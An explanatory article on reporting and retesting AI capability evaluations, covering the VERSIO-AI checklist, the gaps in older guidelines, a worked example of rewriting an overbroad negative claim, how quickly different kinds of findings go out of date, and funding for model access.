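Most people learn about an evaluation from one sentence in an abstract or a headline. That sentence has to include which system the researchers tested and when, how they ran it, and what they compared it with.

### The VERSIO-AI checklist

VERSIO-AI v1.2, which Gringras and Salahshoor published in an appendix to *Frontier Lag*, has 13 items in four groups.

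| Items | What the paper should report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Exact model version, provider and access method, test dates | "ChatGPT" in the paper is the ChatGPT of today |
| 4–6 | Tier and the reason for choosing it, the kind of capability claim, the comparison | A small model's failure is a failure of AI |
| 7–11 | Reasoning mode and effort, tools, scaffold, prompting | The model failed with every aid available to it |
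| 12–13 | Sampling settings, runs per question, whether the conclusion fits the evidence | One run is typical, and "failed here" means "cannot" |

The dates matter because developers change models without changing their names. Fortune (2023) described a study, co-written by James Zou of Stanford, in which ChatGPT's results differed greatly between March and June of that year. If a paper had given only the name, readers could not have told whether it tested the March or the June version.

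Item 5 requires researchers to declare whether their claim is about the frontier, models in ordinary use or one tier. The claim has to fit the model they tested. A paper on GPT-5.4 mini would fail with a claim about the frontier but pass with one about models in ordinary use, so the checklist doesn't require anyone to test an expensive model.

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject, without review, any paper that omits the model version, the kind of claim or the reasoning mode (items 1, 5 and 7). Reporting these takes about two sentences. Their separate specification uses a different rule, based on the version and the test date, and they acknowledge they haven't reconciled the two rules. Requiring all four details would be better, since a date takes a few words and is sometimes the only clue to which version was tested.

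None of the 13 items is devoted to how hard the researchers tried to raise the score, or to the grading program, though both can change a result by many points. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, unlike VERSIO-AI, also requires developers who didn't test the final version of a model to estimate how far its capability differs from that of the version they tested. An academic paper on an older model could usefully do the same by giving the model's distance from the frontier in ECI points.

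VERSIO-AI is a proposal by two authors, Gringras and Salahshoor, whereas STREAM's developers consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Gringras and Salahshoor opened the September version of VERSIO-AI to comment for 60 days and expected items 5 and 12 to change most. No journal or funder appears to have adopted the checklist yet, and there appears to be little, if any, published criticism of it.

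### Older guidelines

Gringras and Salahshoor argue that existing guidelines don't cover the most common kind of study, in which researchers try an off-the-shelf model on a practical task. CONSORT-AI, for example, is for clinical trials. The closest is TRIPOD-LLM, a medical guideline with 19 main items and 50 sub-items, but they say it leaves out the model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold.

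This overstates the gap. TRIPOD-LLM does ask for the model's name, version and last date of training, according to the systematic review *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*. Researchers also use it for off-the-shelf tests, as in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*. If the rest of the description is right, the guideline mainly omits the model's settings and tools.

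Researchers often don't follow the guidelines they already have. In the review of trials, 23.0 per cent of articles reported the model version as required. Some articles that named "GPT-4" partly met the requirement as written, although several models with different abilities share that name. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* found that 27.6 per cent of 246 radiology studies gave the exact version and 35.8 per cent gave the date of access. Another checklist will therefore change little unless journals enforce it.

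### Rewriting "AI cannot diagnose condition X"

Suppose a team gives a small model, K-mini, 200 case histories. Half the patients have condition X and half have a disease that resembles it. The model must choose between the two, and it is right in 124 cases. The team concludes in its abstract that "AI cannot diagnose condition X."

With the model and test date named, the result becomes "K-mini (version 2026-02-10), tested in March 2026, chose the right diagnosis in 62 per cent of 200 cases." Including the score also makes "cannot" look wrong as a description of what the model did.

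The settings and tools come next, as in "with reasoning mode off, no web search and one attempt per case". A doctor whose hospital runs K-mini with search can now see that the result may not apply there.

The team then adds how it chose the prompt, "using the best of four prompts, chosen on 40 other cases". This shows that the team did only a little elicitation and didn't use the test cases to pick the prompt.

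The next sentence gives the reference scores: "Guessing would score 50 per cent, and three specialists with the same notes averaged 84." Without them, a reader might think 62 per cent is a respectable score.

Last, the team works out what the result bounds. The 95 per cent interval runs from 55 to 69, so this set-up does worse than the specialists and probably better than guessing. The lower end is also a floor for AI as a whole, which could reach at least about 55 per cent on such cases in March 2026. There is no upper bound on what K-mini could do with better handling, or on what a stronger system could do. The abstract might then read:

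> In March 2026, K-mini (version 2026-02-10), with reasoning off and no web search, chose the right diagnosis in 62 per cent of 200 cases (95 per cent interval 55 to 69). Guessing would score 50 per cent, and three specialists averaged 84 per cent. The study used the best of four prompts and tested no frontier model or purpose-built system, so its result is not an upper limit on how well AI can diagnose condition X.

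A team that wants to make a broad negative claim has to test more systems and put more effort into getting good results from them. It could then write that "none of four systems, including the top-ranked general-purpose model and a tool built for this disease, came within 10 points of the specialists in March 2026, after three weeks' work on prompts and tools". That would be a serious finding about AI, but it still wouldn't justify saying that AI "cannot" do the task. The title needs the same care, since many people read only the title.

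### Which conclusions age fastest

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) examined 40 evaluations that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. Even papers published quickly sometimes tested old models. One paper appeared three days after acceptance, but its newest model was about 287 days old. The newest models in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 were between 455 and 722 days old.

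Iacono chose the studies by hand and coded them alone, so the figures describe these 40 papers and not the whole field. Only three of the papers had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor model.

The paper's more useful contribution is a proposal about which claims age fastest. The examples below apply it to condition X.

| Kind of claim | Example | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Capability or ranking | K-mini scores 62 per cent, below another model | Fast |
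| Behaviour of a product | The chatbot refuses one question in ten | Fast |
| Errors and mechanisms | The model misses the disease in young patients | Varies |
| Effects on people and institutions | Doctors trust confident answers too much | Often slowly |

In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, Reiter (2026) similarly expects performance comparisons to stay relevant for a few months, and findings about problems and users' needs to last much longer. A comparison of two prompts can become outdated as quickly as a comparison of two models, because the prompt that suited GPT-4o may not suit GPT-5.4.

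Findings about how models behave go out of date sooner than this suggests. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises a Nature report on 50 widely cited behaviours that researchers described between late 2022 and late 2025. When other researchers ran the original prompts on 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026, nearly half of the behaviours had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after publication. One, overcomplicating simple mathematics, lasted about six weeks. Three grew stronger, including models' preference for their own writing. Developers have most reason to fix well-known faults, so obscure ones may last longer.

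Effects on people can change quickly too if they depend on what the model can do. METR's estimates for experienced programmers, for example, moved from a slowdown to a probable speed-up within about a year. A finding that doctors over-trust confident answers should last longer, because it depends more on the doctors than on the model.

Claims that AI cannot do a task become outdated most easily, since a single success by any system disproves them. Saying that AI can do it is much safer, because once one system has reached 62 per cent, that result stands even if a successor scores lower, though the product that reached it may change or disappear.

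People also keep using old models. Fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, according to Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher quoted by UA.News, even though the newest models almost never invent them. A warning about fabricated references can therefore be out of date for the newest models but still apply to the papers a journal editor receives.

### When to test again

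The statement that K-mini scored 62 per cent in March 2026 never needs a retest, but four events should prompt a retest of any claim about what AI can do now.

The most obvious reason to test again is a new frontier model. Testing every release would be wasteful, so an evaluator might wait until the frontier has risen by 5 or 6 ECI points, about half the usual gain between generations. At the pace of 2023 to 2026, that would mean retesting roughly every five months.

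A new purpose-built system is easier to miss than a new general-purpose model, because general rankings rarely include one. Someone has to watch the products and benchmarks in the system's own field. A much better scaffold for an existing model should also count as a reason to test again.

A large fall in price can increase what AI can do within a fixed budget, even if nobody releases a better model. If the price falls to a tenth, the same money buys ten attempts instead of one. If the user can check the answers and the attempts are independent, that could raise the chance of solving a task from 10 per cent to 65 per cent.

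When a score comes near the test's maximum, the evaluator needs harder tasks rather than a rerun.

Iacono adds the withdrawal of the tested model, a material change in its tools or routing, and a review date fixed in advance. Routing means choosing which of several models behind a single product name handles a request. Anthropic, for example, could send Claude Fable 5 requests that triggered its safeguards to Opus 4.8, so a score on sensitive questions might partly reflect the older model's answers.

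Release day is a poor time for the retest. Companies that host open models tend to serve new ones worse than established ones, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. On one science benchmark, GLM-4.6 scored around 80 per cent through some providers and below 40 through others. An evaluator can use the developer's own service, or wait until the hosted model's score on a public benchmark matches the published score.

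### A small set for cheap retests

Iacono suggests choosing a few cases in advance for testing successor models, such as difficult items, important failures and cases near a threshold. These cases are the most likely to change the conclusion, but they can't give an overall score, so the set should also include some cases drawn at random.

The team studying condition X could keep 60 of its 200 cases out of the published data, 40 chosen at random and 20 chosen from those K-mini got wrong. When a new model comes out, the team runs both models on all 60. The team has to rerun K-mini because some of its failures were due to chance. If K-mini now gets 5 of the 20 failures right and the new model gets 14, the improvement is 9 cases, not 14.

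Suppose that on the 40 random cases the new model gets 14 right that K-mini missed and misses 4 that K-mini got right. The gain is 25 points, and the earlier formula for paired results gives a standard error of 9.8, so the interval runs from about 6 to 44. This result justifies a full test but is too imprecise to replace one. A set this small would usually miss a gain of 10 points, so finding no clear change wouldn't confirm the old conclusion.

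The team should also keep the prompts, code, grading rules and original answers. Epoch AI found that one model's score varied from 74 to 80 per cent depending on the settings, so a retest with different software could show a gain unrelated to the model. The safest plan is to run the new model twice, once with the old set-up to see what changed with the model, and once with a new set-up, tuned on other cases, to get a better estimate of the ceiling.

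Every retest sends the unpublished cases to a company's servers, so they won't stay secret for ever. The team can choose a service whose terms rule out training on customers' data, and can replace a few cases with recent ones at each retest.

Iacono recommends leaving the original analysis intact and publishing each retest as a dated addition, whatever the result. Here the addition might read: "October 2026: on 40 unpublished cases, a newer model was right in 35 and K-mini in 25. A full test will follow." For a paper still in review, a note added at acceptance can list the models released since the test and the conclusions they might affect, even if there is no money for a rerun.

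### Money and access

Many academics would test better models if they could afford to, though Gringras and Salahshoor didn't measure how much of the lag is due to cost. They warn that without funding for access, independent groups may be limited to older models on free tiers, while a few well-funded laboratories with close ties to industry do the rest of the testing.

It would be a loss if those independent groups gave up. The law professor Julia Powles argues in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that without them, the only checks on AI development are inside the companies. Even a slow outside study of an older model can find faults that the developer has no reason to publicise.

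A small budget does not justify writing "AI" when the study tested K-mini. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers give specific reasons for their choice of model. Being able to afford only that model is a good reason, and so is wanting a model that others can download and run unchanged years later, even if it is weaker than the best commercial one.

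Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals collect the three core items in their submission forms and ask reviewers whether the tested set-up supports the conclusion. This would take little effort and should improve the wording, but it wouldn't give researchers access to better models. They therefore also want funders to include model access in grants, though this wouldn't help researchers without grants. The grants should pay for the best model available when testing begins, because any model named in the application may be two generations old by then.

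They also mention that developers could subsidise academic access. That might help more people sooner, but it would let a company decide who tests its products, so funders' money is better for critical work. Nobody has yet shown that any of these measures narrows the gap. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, and they note that linking any change to the checklist would take a separate study.
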